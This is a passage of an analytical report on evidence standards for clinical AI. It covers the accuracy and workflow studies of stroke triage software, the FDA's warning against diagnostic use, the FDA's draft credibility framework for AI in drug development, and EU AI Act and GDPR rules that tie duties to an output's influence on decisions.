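*Impact of an automated large vessel occlusion detection tool on clinical workflow* (Soun, Zolyan and colleagues, 2023) studied a rival program, RAPID LVO, at a specialist stroke centre in California, comparing 439 patients from before its installation with 321 from afterwards. In the later group, the program had a sensitivity of 0.96, a specificity of 0.85, a positive predictive value of 0.53 and a negative predictive value of 0.99. That means about 85 alerts, 40 of them false, and two missed blockages among the other 236 patients.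 The specificity in the maker's own test had been 0.956. Many of the false alerts came from arteries that were narrowed but not blocked. Soun and colleagues suspect that such narrowing was unusually common among their patients, over a third of whom identified as Asian or Pacific Islander.

The largest of these studies tracked Viz.ai's software across a network of urban and rural hospitals throughout 2021. *Automated detection of intracranial large vessel occlusions using Viz.ai software* (Karamchandani, Helms and colleagues, 2022) compared the software's results for 3,851 patients with specialist neuroradiologists' readings. The specialists found 220 blockages in the arteries the software was meant to check. The software flagged 172 of these, missed 48 and sent 109 false alerts.

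| What the team does with the output | The figure that matters most | RAPID LVO | Viz.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens flagged scans first | Share of blockages flagged | 96% | 78% |
| Treats because of an alert | Share of alerts that are real | 53% | 61% |
| Stands down without an alert | Blockages among unflagged patients | 2 in 236 | 48 in 3,570 |

Both programs look useful for triage. A specialist who gets a false alert spends a few minutes on a scan that someone had to read anyway, although a team that gets too many may start to ignore them. When Viz.ai's software misses a blockage, the patient gets ordinary care instead of faster care. Neither study's accuracy figures measure the time that triage is supposed to save.

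The same figures don't justify treating a patient on the basis of an alert alone. About two in five of the Viz.ai alerts and nearly half of the RAPID alerts were false. A doctor who took an alert as the diagnosis would often send a patient for a catheter procedure, or by ambulance to another hospital, when there was no blockage to remove.

A negative predictive value of 99% is weaker grounds for standing down than it may seem, because a program that never sent an alert would have scored 94% in the Viz.ai network, where fewer than 6% of the patients had one of these blockages. When the real program sends no alert, a patient's risk falls from about 1 in 18 to 1 in 74. A doctor would therefore have to read, on average, 74 scans without alerts to find one blocked artery. Soun and colleagues cite evidence that reopening the artery helps at least one in every three patients treated, so it is hard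 to see how a doctor could refuse to read them.

The accuracy also depends on which arteries are counted. When RAPID didn't flag a blockage in an artery it isn't cleared to check, Soun and colleagues scored the result as a "true negative". This tests the program fairly against its label, but a negative predictive value of 0.99 is then not the chance that the patient's arteries are all open.

Karamchandani and colleagues therefore ran a second analysis, which added the first branches of the middle cerebral artery, known as M2. Sensitivity fell from 78.2% to 60.6%, and the risk for a patient without an alert rose to 1 in 25. Subtracting one set of counts from the other shows that the software had flagged 45 of the 138 patients with an M2 blockage. Those 45 alerts count as false alarms in the main analysis but as correct in the second. They would be useful to a triage team, but a doctor who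 took the lack of an alert to rule out a blockage would overlook the other 93 patients, some of whom might benefit from thrombectomy.

### Whether alerts bring treatment forward

After the California hospital began using RAPID, radiologists' reports came out in 22 minutes on average, down from 31. The gain was clear only among residents (doctors still in training), whose average fell from 31 minutes to 7 when there was a blockage. Soun and colleagues suggest that less experienced readers may have relied more on the tool. If so, some of the time saved came from weakening the independent check that justifies requiring less evidence for triage software.

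Treatment did not start sooner with the software. The median time from arrival to the start of thrombectomy was 97 minutes before the software was introduced and 101 minutes after, and patients in the later group were in worse condition when they left hospital, even after adjustment for how ill they were on arrival. The later period included the peak of Covid admissions, so the software may not have caused these results. It also could have saved little time at this hospital, because the stroke team goes with the patient to the scanner and often reads the images there before any alert arrives.

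*Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial with a better result. The researchers switched on Viz.ai's alerts at four Houston hospitals one after another, in a mostly random order. Among 243 patients who had thrombectomy, the procedure started 11.2 minutes sooner with the software (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 18.2). The share of patients who could live independently after 90 days did not differ significantly.

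The trial was too small to settle that last point. *AI Decision Support for Emergency Triage of Large Vessel Occlusion* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites pooled data in which each hour of delay lowered the share of patients who regained independence by 5.2 percentage points. At that rate, saving 11 minutes would raise the share by about one percentage point. The death rate in the trial fell from 31% to 13%, far more than such a gain could explain, and Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues had no clear explanation.

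Besides the alert, the app gave hospitals an image viewer and a group chat for the whole stroke team, and staff knew that colleagues could see how fast they were working. Any of these might have saved the 11 minutes. The trial also included only people who had thrombectomy, so it left out any patient whose blockage the software missed and nobody treated. The result is good evidence that the whole package helps with triage, but it doesn't show that the alert can be relied on for diagnosis.

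Other favourable findings are weaker. *The implementation of an artificial intelligence-based software for large vessel occlusion stroke* (Akhter, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reported faster treatment after a hospital adopted Viz.ai's product, but it was a before-and-after study of 222 patients, and one author works for the company. *Artificial intelligence in neurovascular surgery* (Li, Zhang and Zong, 2026) found few neutral or negative results in the published literature, which suggests that some have gone unpublished.

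One of the exceptions, *CATalyze-AI* (Olive-Gadea, Rizzo and colleagues, July 2026), studied two hospitals in Catalonia that can't perform thrombectomy. A neurologist elsewhere examines each patient by video and decides whether to send them to a specialist centre 30 to 60 minutes away. The hospitals used Methinks, a program that Europe also classes as a triage aid and that can look for blockages on a plain CT scan, without dye. The researchers encouraged neurologists to transfer a patient without waiting for an angiogram if the program gave a "high probability" result from the plain scan and their own judgement agreed.

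The neurologists didn't decide any faster. The median time from arrival to the transfer request was 59 minutes for the 129 patients before the change and 61 for the 136 after it, and the adjusted difference of 2.4 minutes in the software's favour could easily have been chance. Patients reached thrombectomy about half an hour sooner, but Olive-Gadea and colleagues think a rise in angiograms at the local hospital is a more likely cause than the software. The share of patients who had one there rose from 28% to 81% over the same period, so the specialist centre had fewer scans to repeat.

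The researchers think clinicians preferred findings they could see for themselves to the output of an algorithm. If so, the doctors turned down the researchers' offer to use the output for a higher-stakes decision than triage. The results support the doctors' caution. Among transferred patients, 41 of the 62 with a "high probability" plain scan had thrombectomy, as did 20 of the 69 with a "low probability" scan. If a low result had been enough to keep patients at the local hospital, about a third of those who needed the procedure would not have been transferred for it.

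Software may still be better than people at this task. Zhou and colleagues pooled ten studies of plain CT scans and found that programs that read only the images had a sensitivity of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for expert readers, with similar specificity. But they recommend using the programs only to prompt expert review or further scans. An angiogram shows the arteries much more clearly, so outperforming experts on a plain scan doesn't make that scan a good basis for treatment.

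### The FDA's warning

In April 2022 the FDA sent health care providers a letter, *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022), warning that "providers may not be aware of the intended use" of these products. It reminded them that the software can't rule out a blockage and may not check every artery, and that an imaging specialist still has to interpret every scan. The FDA added that relying on the software for diagnosis could lead to injury or death.

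The FDA attributed its concern to "information from real-world use" but did not say how many cases were involved. Kunst and colleagues (2023) later checked two cleared products against radiologists' reports at two stroke centres. Their study came out in May 2023, more than a year after the FDA's letter, and the FDA added it to the letter that July.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity the maker reported | 97% | 87.8% |
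| Sensitivity in the two main target arteries | 85.3% | 90.7% |
| Sensitivity with M2 branches added | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Sensitivity in all the large arteries studied | 59.9% | 59.4% |
| Scans with no result from the software | 79 of 704 | 20 of 642 |

In the main target arteries, one product did worse than its maker had reported and the other did slightly better. When the researchers counted all the large arteries, both products missed about two in five blockages. At hospital A, the software also produced no result for one scan in nine. Someone relying on phone alerts might not be able to tell such a failure from a scan in which the software found no blockage.

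These figures show that the products would be unsafe as diagnostic tests, but not how many doctors were using them that way. The American College of Radiology, whose members took part in the FDA-funded study, explained how this could happen (ACR, 2023). The manufacturer's phone app sends the result straight to the people who decide on treatment, with "minimal to no warning" that it is for triage only. They may act before a radiologist has checked it, especially where no expert is available to read the scan at once. In the Houston trial, alerts often arrived before the angiogram was available on the hospital's image system. A radiologist quoted in Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Issues Advisory on Use of AI and Machine Learning* thought that any over-reliance might come from teams trying to do the right thing for a patient under time pressure.

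Researchers have also described the software in diagnostic terms. Karamchandani and colleagues warn doctors not to rule out a blockage because there was no alert, but they conclude that the software gives high confidence for "ruling in" one, even though 39% of the alerts in their study were false. They add that the software may be most valuable where no specialist is available to read the scan, which is where the safeguard behind the triage label is weakest.

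The FDA had limited means of responding. It could advise clinicians, work with makers on how they explain the products, and collect reports of injuries, which makers and hospitals must file. It couldn't order doctors to stop using the software for diagnosis, because clinicians are free to use a product outside its label, as BioWorld's *FDA advises on intended use of software used for patients* pointed out. A product also doesn't gain a new intended use merely because its maker knows that clinicians use it this way.

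The rules have changed little since. The FDA left its advice unchanged in July 2023, and by mid-2026 it had not amended the triage rule it first published in 2020. In June 2025 it added the rule on combined detection and diagnosis software to the regulations, so a maker that wants its product to inform a diagnosis can see what evidence it would need. But newer stroke products can still take the triage route. Innolitics' *Brainomix 360 Triage LVO* entry describes one that also sends previews to phones and carries the same instruction not to use it to make or confirm a diagnosis. It is unclear whether doctors understand the limits better than they did in 2022. Soun and colleagues called for research on how members of a stroke team use these tools, and Olive-Gadea and colleagues were still asking for it three years later.

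### Choosing a label the product can pass

A sceptic could take this history as a reason to distrust evaluation by use altogether, because the maker writes the intended use and triage is the easiest claim to prove. A company whose program might fail a reader study can call it triage software, test it on a few hundred stored scans, and sell it to hospitals where tired doctors will predictably use it for diagnosis at night.

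Some evidence suggests that developers adjust their goals to fit what a tool can do. *Burying the Lead* (Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues, 2025) examined ten published designs for clinical tools that learn from the text of health records. In three, the developers had trained the model to predict something other than what the clinical goal required. One team wanted to match patients with back pain to the best treatment, but its data recorded only where patients had been referred, not whether they got better. Another wanted to detect depression that doctors were missing in cancer patients, but used records in which a missed case appears as "no depression". The third wanted to sort referrals to ear, nose and throat specialists by official priority criteria, but trained its model on past decisions that hadn't always followed those criteria.

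All three teams knew about the problem but continued, justifying their work by other goals, such as saving time or testing whether an extra source of data improved predictions. The back-pain paper's abstract still referred to "suggesting optimal treatments". Kernahan and colleagues worry that teams lose sight of the original clinical problem, because a tool that makes a process faster can look like progress even if it doesn't improve decisions. Their sample is small and consists of research projects, not products seeking clearance. The teams were limited by their data, and nothing suggests they were looking for an easier test. The study therefore makes the sceptic's worry plausible but doesn't show that any stroke company acted this way.

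A counterargument is that a modest label is often accurate, and that a program that can't diagnose a stroke may still get a patient to treatment 11 minutes sooner. A regulator that demanded proof of diagnostic accuracy would have kept it out of the Houston hospitals. Kernahan and colleagues accept that good designers revise their goals as they learn more about a problem. They object to teams that change the goal without asking whether the new one is worth achieving, and then describe the result as if they had met the old one.

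This reply works well for software that only reorders a radiologist's list, because the label describes what the software does and the radiologist's work stays the same. It is less convincing when the alert goes to the person who decides on treatment, because the label is then accurate only if other people behave as the maker says they will, which the maker can't guarantee. A regulator could meet this objection and still evaluate software by its use if it asked for evidence on the use that the product's design makes likely, such as a trial of what doctors do when an alert reaches them before the radiologist's report. This would be a modest extension of the rule, which already requires makers to describe how the algorithm affects clinical practice.

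### Evidence for four different uses

Fazilati, Rajabi and colleagues (2026), in *TRIAGE*, propose a framework that matches evidence to the intended use of diagnostic AI more finely than the US classes do. It covers screening, triage, second reading and confirmatory testing. They want developers to choose and report measures that suit the use, including predictive values that reflect how common the disease is, results on patients from other hospitals, net benefit where the output informs a decision, and practical measures such as how quickly the software returns a result. The framework is a guide to choosing measures, based on a narrative review, so it can't show that following it leads to better decisions.

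For stroke software, the four uses would need quite different studies. *Screening* would mean running the program on every head scan, which would produce many false alerts because blockages are rare. Hospitals can end up screening by accident. The two Catalan hospitals labelled 872 scans as suspected stroke in a period when the official registry recorded only 423 stroke evaluations. Olive-Gadea and colleagues recommend using such tools only when doctors already have good reason to suspect a blockage. For *triage*, the best evidence is a trial like the one in Houston, with time to treatment as the outcome and some way of tracking the patients the software missed.

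In a *second reading*, a radiologist forms an opinion before seeing the software's result, so a study of this use has to show whether her final answers improve. An alert that arrives before anyone has looked at the scan can't be a second reading. In a hospital with no radiologist on duty at night, a doctor who sends a patient for thrombectomy because of the alert is using it as *confirmation*, even if the software was cleared for triage. Evidence for that use would have to show few false alerts and few misses, in every artery that doctors treat and among that hospital's own patients. RAPID gave far too many false alerts in California to meet that standard, and the two products in the study by Kunst and colleagues missed far too many cases.

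## The FDA's framework for AI evidence about drugs

For drugs, the FDA has proposed that a company rate its AI model by the decision the output feeds and by how much other evidence goes into that decision, rather than by sorting software into classes. The higher the rating, the more proof the FDA expects. The method comes from the January 2025 draft guidance that defines a context of use. This was the FDA's first guidance on AI in drug development, although companies were already submitting such evidence. According to the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, its drug centre handled more than 500 submissions with AI components from 2016 to 2023.

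The draft guidance covers AI that produces information for a decision about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It excludes drug discovery and office work that doesn't affect patients or study results. The guidance could therefore cover a language model when it picks out side effects from patients' reports but not when it drafts a company's application. Its recommendations are not binding.

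### The seven steps

The FDA asks a company to:

1. Define the *question of interest*, meaning the specific question, decision or concern that the model addresses.
2. Define the context of use, including what other evidence will help answer the question.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Write a plan for establishing the model's credibility in that context.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Report the results and any departures from the plan.
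7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

"Credibility" here means trust, backed by evidence, in a model's performance in a particular context of use. A company has to establish it separately for each context.

*Model risk*, in step 3, is the possibility that an output leads to a wrong decision that harms someone, which the FDA says is "not risk intrinsic to the model". Model risk combines ratings of model influence and decision consequence. *Model influence* is how much the model's output counts relative to the other evidence on the question. *Decision consequence* is how bad the outcome could be if the decision is wrong, and the FDA wants companies to consider both the probability and the severity of harm.

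Companies have to rate influence and consequence separately. The consequence rating doesn't depend on how the model is used, so having someone double-check the output can lower the influence rating but not the consequence rating.

### Drug A and Drug B

The FDA works through two invented examples. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so in earlier trials every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. Some of them turned out to be at low risk. For the next trial, the company wants to use a model to predict each participant's risk from baseline characteristics and laboratory results, and to send the low-risk participants home. The model's prediction would be the only basis for that decision. If it wrongly rates someone as low-risk, that person could have the reaction far from proper treatment. The FDA rates both influence and consequence as high, so the model risk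 is high.

Drug B is an injection that comes in multidose vials. A camera system with an AI model checks the fill level of every vial. A badly filled vial could lead to medication errors, for example if a nurse can't draw out the full labelled amount, so the consequence is again high. But before releasing a batch, the manufacturer also measures the volume in a representative sample of vials. The FDA therefore rates the model's influence as low and its risk as medium.

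If the manufacturer stopped measuring the samples, the model would be the only evidence about the fill level, as the Drug A model was about the trial's participants. The camera, the software and the error rate would stay the same, and a badly filled vial would be as dangerous as before. The FDA doesn't discuss this variation, but the last row of the table follows from its reasoning.

| Case | Evidence behind the decision | Influence | Consequence | Model risk |
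|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | Model only | High | High | High |
| Drug B | Model and measured samples | Low | High | Medium |
| Drug B without samples | Model only | High | High | High |

The "low" rating for Drug B seems to understate the camera's influence, even with the samples. If the filling machine is set wrong and underfills every vial, any sample will reveal it. But if a nozzle sticks now and then and leaves one vial in a hundred short, a sample of 20 will contain no short vials about 82% of the time. The camera is then the only check on those vials. Its influence is low for the first kind of fault and high for the second, and a single rating for "fill volume" hides the difference.

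### What a higher rating requires

The FDA may ask for very little information about a low-risk model, but for a high-risk one it may ask for everything on a long list, and more. The list includes the model's inputs and structure, the source of its training data, proof that the test data were independent, and confidence intervals on every performance figure. The company should also set stricter performance criteria for a high-risk model and explain them in more detail. If people will work with the output, the company should test how well they and the model perform together, a test that makers of stroke triage software didn't have to run.

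The FDA urges companies to discuss the risk rating and the plan with it before they start testing. If a model falls short at step 7, the company can test more rigorously or add training data, introduce controls to reduce the risk, change the modelling approach, or give up or revise the context of use. It can also bring in other evidence so that the model has less influence. For Drug A, that might mean a blood test a few hours after the dose, which a doctor would read before anyone went home. The model would be no more accurate, but it would not have to meet as high a standard.

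Some models stay in use for years, especially in factories. The FDA wants manufacturers to monitor how these models perform, decide in advance what would trigger retesting, and assess changes through the plant's quality system. If a change affects performance, the manufacturer may have to repeat parts of the plan and report to the agency.

Monitoring a model's accuracy could miss drift from its approved use, such as a manufacturer's decision to stop measuring samples. The FDA's ordinary rules on changing how a company makes and tests an approved drug would probably catch that case. It is less clear what would catch a trial doctor who relies on the model's score instead of reading the blood test as required.

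### The engineering standard behind the method

The FDA took the first three steps from ASME V&V 40, a standard that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers issued in 2018 for computer simulations of medical devices. "V&V" stands for verification, which checks that the software solves its equations correctly, and validation, which checks its predictions against reality. *Credibility Evidence for Computational Patient Models* explains that the standard helps engineers decide how rigorous to be, given the model risk, but doesn't teach them how to do either check. FDA staff later proposed using the standard for simulations of how drugs move through the body, according to *Development of best practices in physiologically based pharmacokinetic modeling*, a workshop summary.

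*Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates* (Park and Lee, 2026) applies the standard to one model with two uses. Surgeons screw these metal plates onto broken ribs. In the first use, the simulation alone would show whether extra screw holes weaken a plate. In the second, it would predict how pre-bent plates perform, and physical bending tests would provide further evidence. Park and Lee rated the consequence as medium for both uses because a failed plate could require another operation. They rated the simulation's influence as high for the first use and medium for the second.

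The standard then divides credibility into factors, such as the number of samples tested, and defines two to four grades of rigour for each. Park and Lee assessed 23 factors. They chose grades strict enough for the first use and applied them to both, because work that earns a higher grade also satisfies the lower ones. A model that meets the stricter standard doesn't need separate testing for an easier use that relies on the same predictions, so the lower rating saves work only if the model isn't also needed for the harder use.

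The simulation came within 5% of the physical tests, inside the 10% limit Park and Lee had set for the second use. For the first use, it predicted that extra holes would change performance by less than 0.2%, but nobody physically tested a plate with extra holes. The grades also involved a good deal of judgement. Park and Lee aimed for one of the top two grades on factors with three or four possible grades, but accepted the lowest for the number and range of test conditions because they had used only one condition. That may be reasonable for a plate that has to pass one standard bending test, but another team could have decided differently.

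The FDA acknowledges that the engineering standard was meant for physics-based models. The equations for bending metal also apply to plates that nobody has tested, whereas a model trained on patients' records may fail on patients unlike those in the records. The FDA therefore needed a different list of evidence for step 4, with much more about data and training. It didn't give the items grades like those in the engineering standard, so a company with a medium-risk model has less guidance than Park and Lee had.

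### Ratings without pass marks

"High" covers a wide range of risks, and the FDA doesn't attach a number to it. Both of its examples stop at step 3, so they don't show how accurate the Drug A model would have to be. The FDA lists sensitivity, predictive values and AUC among the measures for evaluating models, but it doesn't match them to decisions. For Drug A, the negative predictive value matters most, as it did for sending X-ray patients home.

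A company could work out its own pass mark. Suppose it judges that sending home someone who will have the reaction is about a thousand times as bad as keeping someone in hospital overnight unnecessarily. Its decision threshold is then a risk of about 0.1%. To be 95% confident that the average risk among the people it sends home is below that, it would need about 3,000 test participants whom the model classified as low-risk, none of whom had the reaction. Early trials rarely enrol that many people, so the company would probably have to add other evidence. It could find this out before building anything.

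*Use of the FDA nozzle model to illustrate validation techniques*, a 2017 paper, discusses a blood flow simulation used to predict whether stress will damage red blood cells. It proposes comparing the simulation's error with the gap between the predicted stress and the level that causes damage. If damage starts at 300 units, an error of 50 doesn't matter when the prediction is 100, but it could change the decision when the prediction is 280.

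The FDA has a good reason not to publish one pass mark for every high-risk model. A single figure would be too strict for some drugs and too lax for others, as Jeffrey argued about giving a single verdict on a batch of vaccine. But that reason doesn't explain why the FDA gives no figure for Drug A, an example for which it made up all the facts.

Another weakness is that the company declares the influence rating in advance. Suppose the Drug A company adds a doctor's signature to each decision to send someone home. By the FDA's definition, this should lower the model's influence only if the doctor examines the participant first, because a signature alone isn't evidence. Plans with and without the examination could look very similar on paper, and the examinations could lapse when the doctor is busy, like the bank analyst's checks. Testing people and the model together would help, but only if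 the test resembled an ordinary working day.

### The comments and the status of the draft

More than 100 organisations and individuals commented. The Pharma Letter's *Drugmakers call for clarity as FDA reviews AI use in drug development* reports broad support for a structured framework and warnings that key parts were too vague to be workable. The Association of Clinical Research Organizations, or ACRO (2025), whose members run trials for drug companies, asked for anonymised cases of models that had and had not met the FDA's expectations. It particularly wanted examples of risk ratings, human oversight and monitoring. Such cases would probably help more than longer definitions, because they would show what the FDA accepts in practice.

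ACRO also pointed out that the draft doesn't explain how to rate linked models. One model might measure tumours on scans and pass the results to a second that predicts who is responding to treatment. ACRO wanted companies to choose whether to rate such models separately or together, and to explain why. That seems too lenient. If rated separately, the first model could get a low influence rating because it only feeds the second, even if its mistakes pass straight through to the decision.

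*Stakeholders seek clarity in FDA's AI in regulatory decision-making draft guidance* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes several other objections. The biotechnology lobby group BIO noted that drug companies often use vendors' models without full access to them, which would make it hard to supply the details in step 4. The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy asked which risks the FDA had in mind, since its examples concern direct harm to patients rather than errors in the information behind a regulatory decision. This is a serious gap. Drug A is about running a trial and Drug B is about running a factory, and neither shows AI supplying evidence that a drug works. An error in that evidence could mislead the FDA and affect everyone who later takes the drug.

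The FDA has not finalised the guidance. Drug Discovery News' *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development* listed it as pending in mid-2026, and IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, still called it a draft in October. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported in July that the agency had lost its commissioner, its chief AI officer and its acting chief information officer. Tala Fakhouri, whom the draft names as a contact, said it was unclear who was now leading the FDA's work on AI.

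In January 2026, the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) endorsed the main ideas in ten joint principles, which appear in EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026). The principles call for a clear context of use, validation and oversight in proportion to the model risk, and tests of "the complete system including human-AI interactions". Each is only a sentence or two long, and none includes a risk matrix or pass marks. In *FDA and EMA Provide Guiding Principles for AI in Drug Development*, Bleifer (2026) notes that the principles aren't formal guidance but expects them to shape what both agencies issue next.

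A similar scheme may be coming for medical devices. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper about devices that use generative AI. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the paper would rate a device by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The Chamber, a business lobby, supports the approach. However, a device can influence a decision without acting independently. A program that only gives patients information might count as having little independence because it can't order a test or a drug, yet it could be the only thing a patient consults before deciding not to see a doctor.

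## Laws that set duties by an output's influence on the decision

Some laws attach binding duties to an output's influence on a decision, whereas the FDA's draft guidance uses that influence to advise drug companies on how much evidence they need. Under these laws, a company may have to do very little unless its tool has enough influence, in which case it must test the tool, document it or tell people about it. Legislators therefore have to decide how much influence triggers these duties and who judges whether a tool has that much.

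### How the EU sorts AI systems

The EU's AI Act applies most of its duties to *high-risk* systems. Under Article 6(1), a system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU product law requires an outside body to assess before sale. This covers many medical devices, lifts and machines. Under Article 6(2), a system is also high-risk if its intended purpose is listed in Annex III, which spans eight areas, including employment, essential services, policing and border control.

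The AI Act permits high-risk systems but requires their providers to manage risks, check the training data, keep logs and make human oversight possible, among other things. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no minimum score. Legislators left the details to technical standards, which are late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had by then published only one, on quality management.

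The European Commission interprets these rules in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the rules authoritatively. In the Commission's view, a provider can't avoid high-risk status by excluding a listed use in its terms of service if its advertising promotes that use. It also can't present a general-purpose system as suitable for almost anything and then disclaim the listed uses that customers could foreseeably make of it.

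This partly answers the complaint that makers can choose an easy label, because the label has to match the marketing. It doesn't help when a maker makes modest claims for a tool and customers predictably use it for more, since foreseeable misuse falls outside the intended purpose.

### The exemption for minor tasks

Article 6(3) exempts an Annex III system that poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The provider must show that the system meets at least one of four conditions. The examples here are from the Commission's draft.

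| Condition | Qualifies | Goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Ranking the applications |
| Improving the result of a finished human activity | Flagging contradictions in finished work | Proposing a substantially different result |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Checking completed benefit decisions for inconsistencies | Proposing outcomes for live cases |
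| Preparing for an assessment | Finding the legal provisions that apply to benefit claims | Recommending how to decide a claim |

The Commission wants providers to read all four exceptions narrowly, because the rules they depart from protect fundamental rights, and to bear in mind that an exempt system shouldn't affect the substance of a decision. But a system that does a narrow task can affect the substance when it makes a mistake. One exempt example is software that marks exact duplicates among the documents in a visa application. If it wrongly marks a new bank statement as a copy of an old one, the official may never open the new one, and the applicant may be refused a visa as a result. The exemption depends on the task the provider intends, so it rests on the assumption that the software does the task properly.

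A system that does *profiling* can't be exempt. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. A customs program that assesses a shipment's risk from its route and container number isn't profiling. Software that checks past hiring decisions for inconsistencies might qualify under the third condition, but it loses the exemption if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. Many of the uses in Annex III consist of evaluating people, so the profiling rule removes much of the exemption that the four conditions seem to offer.

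### Two tools for emergencies

Two of the Commission's examples involve emergency software, one high-risk and one exempt. In the first, software analyses emergency calls waiting in a queue and alerts a human call-taker if a call seems to involve a threat to life. The call-taker then decides whether to give it priority. The Commission considers this software high-risk because it evaluates and classifies calls. In the second, software at the scene of an emergency combines data from rescuers, drones and sensors to show the commander where the casualties are and details such as their body temperatures. This software also relates to a listed use, emergency triage, but it is exempt because it presents facts without evaluating who needs help first.

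The first tool only does triage, so the EU doesn't treat triage as a minor task. Testing whether software evaluates a case is also easier than measuring its influence, but the test can give odd results. A commander with forty casualties and one screen may well use the temperatures on it to decide who gets treated first, even though the screen only displays facts. The Commission also places software that transcribes calls and identifies relevant keywords outside the listed use, but treats an assistant that listens for keywords suggesting a medical emergency as high-risk. A call-taker who sees the word "unconscious" on the screen might react the same way to either.

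Adding a person to the process doesn't take a system off the list. In the Commission's view, human involvement can't change a system's purpose, and can help a provider only as evidence that the system's task is narrow or preparatory. Recruitment software that scores and ranks candidates is high-risk even if recruiters can overrule it, because they use the ranking as a primary input. The rail operator's ranking software would be high-risk even if someone read every application.

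This is stricter than the FDA's approach to drugs, in which separate evidence lowers a model's influence rating. A provider can't avoid the rules by adding a reviewer who approves everything, but a provider who builds in a real independent check also gets no credit for it at this stage.

Providers can't avoid the rules by splitting a system into harmless-looking parts. Suppose one program extracts qualifications from CVs, a second compares them with the job description and a third sorts the results. The first might be exempt on its own, but if the three together shape who gets an interview, the Commission would treat them as a single high-risk system. It would do the same for AI agents that work together towards a listed purpose. A part can keep its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and its output doesn't materially influence how anyone examines a case.

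### Self-assessment and the new dates

The provider itself decides whether the exemption applies. It has to document its reasons before the system goes on the market and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can demand the assessment, overrule it, and fine a provider that misclassified a system to get around the rules.

The European Commission had proposed abolishing this registration. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, kept it but reduced the information that providers must enter. In the preamble, legislators called registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability".

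The Omnibus also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The final guidelines don't seem to have appeared by early December 2026, although Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission intended to adopt them by the end of the year.

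### When a deployer changes the purpose

A *deployer* is an organisation that uses an AI system in its work. Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the duties of a provider if it changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. Suppose a company buys software that organises CVs into a searchable database, which the Commission would exempt. The company then sets it up to score each applicant's suitability, and rejects the lowest scorers. The company is then responsible for risk management, documentation and everything else the law requires of whoever puts a high-risk system on the market. The original maker must cooperate and hand over the necessary information, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system.

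This gives deployers a strong reason not to repurpose software casually, but those that do may be unable to carry out their new duties. Khan and Saeed (2026) write in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* that a company that gives a general-purpose model a medical purpose needs technical documents from the model's developer, but may have no contractual way to get them if the developer refuses. They recommend making those documents a condition of the purchase.

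Article 25 is less well suited to gradual changes in how a system is used. Recruiters might slowly stop reading applications that don't appear on the first page of search results, without anyone altering the software or announcing a new purpose. It is unclear whether this would count as modifying the intended purpose, and the Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. The rule on changed purposes also covers only systems that weren't already high-risk. When an employer expands the role of a system that was already high-risk, the main constraint is Article 26, which requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions.

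### A credit score that counted as a decision

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, contains an older rule about automated decisions. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* on whether a credit score can be such a decision.

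SCHUFA is a German credit agency that gives lenders a score for how likely a person is to meet their payments. A woman who was turned down for a loan asked SCHUFA about the data behind her score. The agency told her the score and outlined its method, but did not disclose how it weighted different factors. It argued that it only supplied information, and that its customers made the decisions.

The Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a consumer's loan application when the score was too low. The Court of Justice was also concerned about a gap in protection. If the score counted only as preparation for the decision, the agency would owe the applicant no explanation under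 these rules, and the bank would owe her one but wouldn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

Under the AI Act, a consumer credit score like SCHUFA's would be high-risk however lenders used it. Credit scoring of individuals is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and no exemption could apply because evaluating a person's finances is profiling. In the GDPR case, whether the score counted as a decision depended on how much weight lenders gave it, so the same score might not be a decision if SCHUFA sent it to a lender that gave it little weight.

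The main reason for the difference is timing. A provider has to classify a system before it goes on the market, when there is little to go on except the declared purpose. A court hearing a complaint can find out what users did. Examining actual use can reveal departures from the declared purpose, but usually only after someone has been refused. It also makes the agency's legal position depend on its customers' habits, which it may not know.

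The Court didn't define "strongly", and a high refusal rate is an imperfect measure of it. Suppose a bank refuses 95 of every 100 applicants with low scores. Some of the 95 may also have had incomes so low that the bank would have refused them anyway. A better measure is how many of the 95 the bank would have accepted if their scores had been high and everything else had been the same. The bank could estimate this by rerunning old applications with different scores, but a rejected applicant couldn't.

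### Three American thresholds

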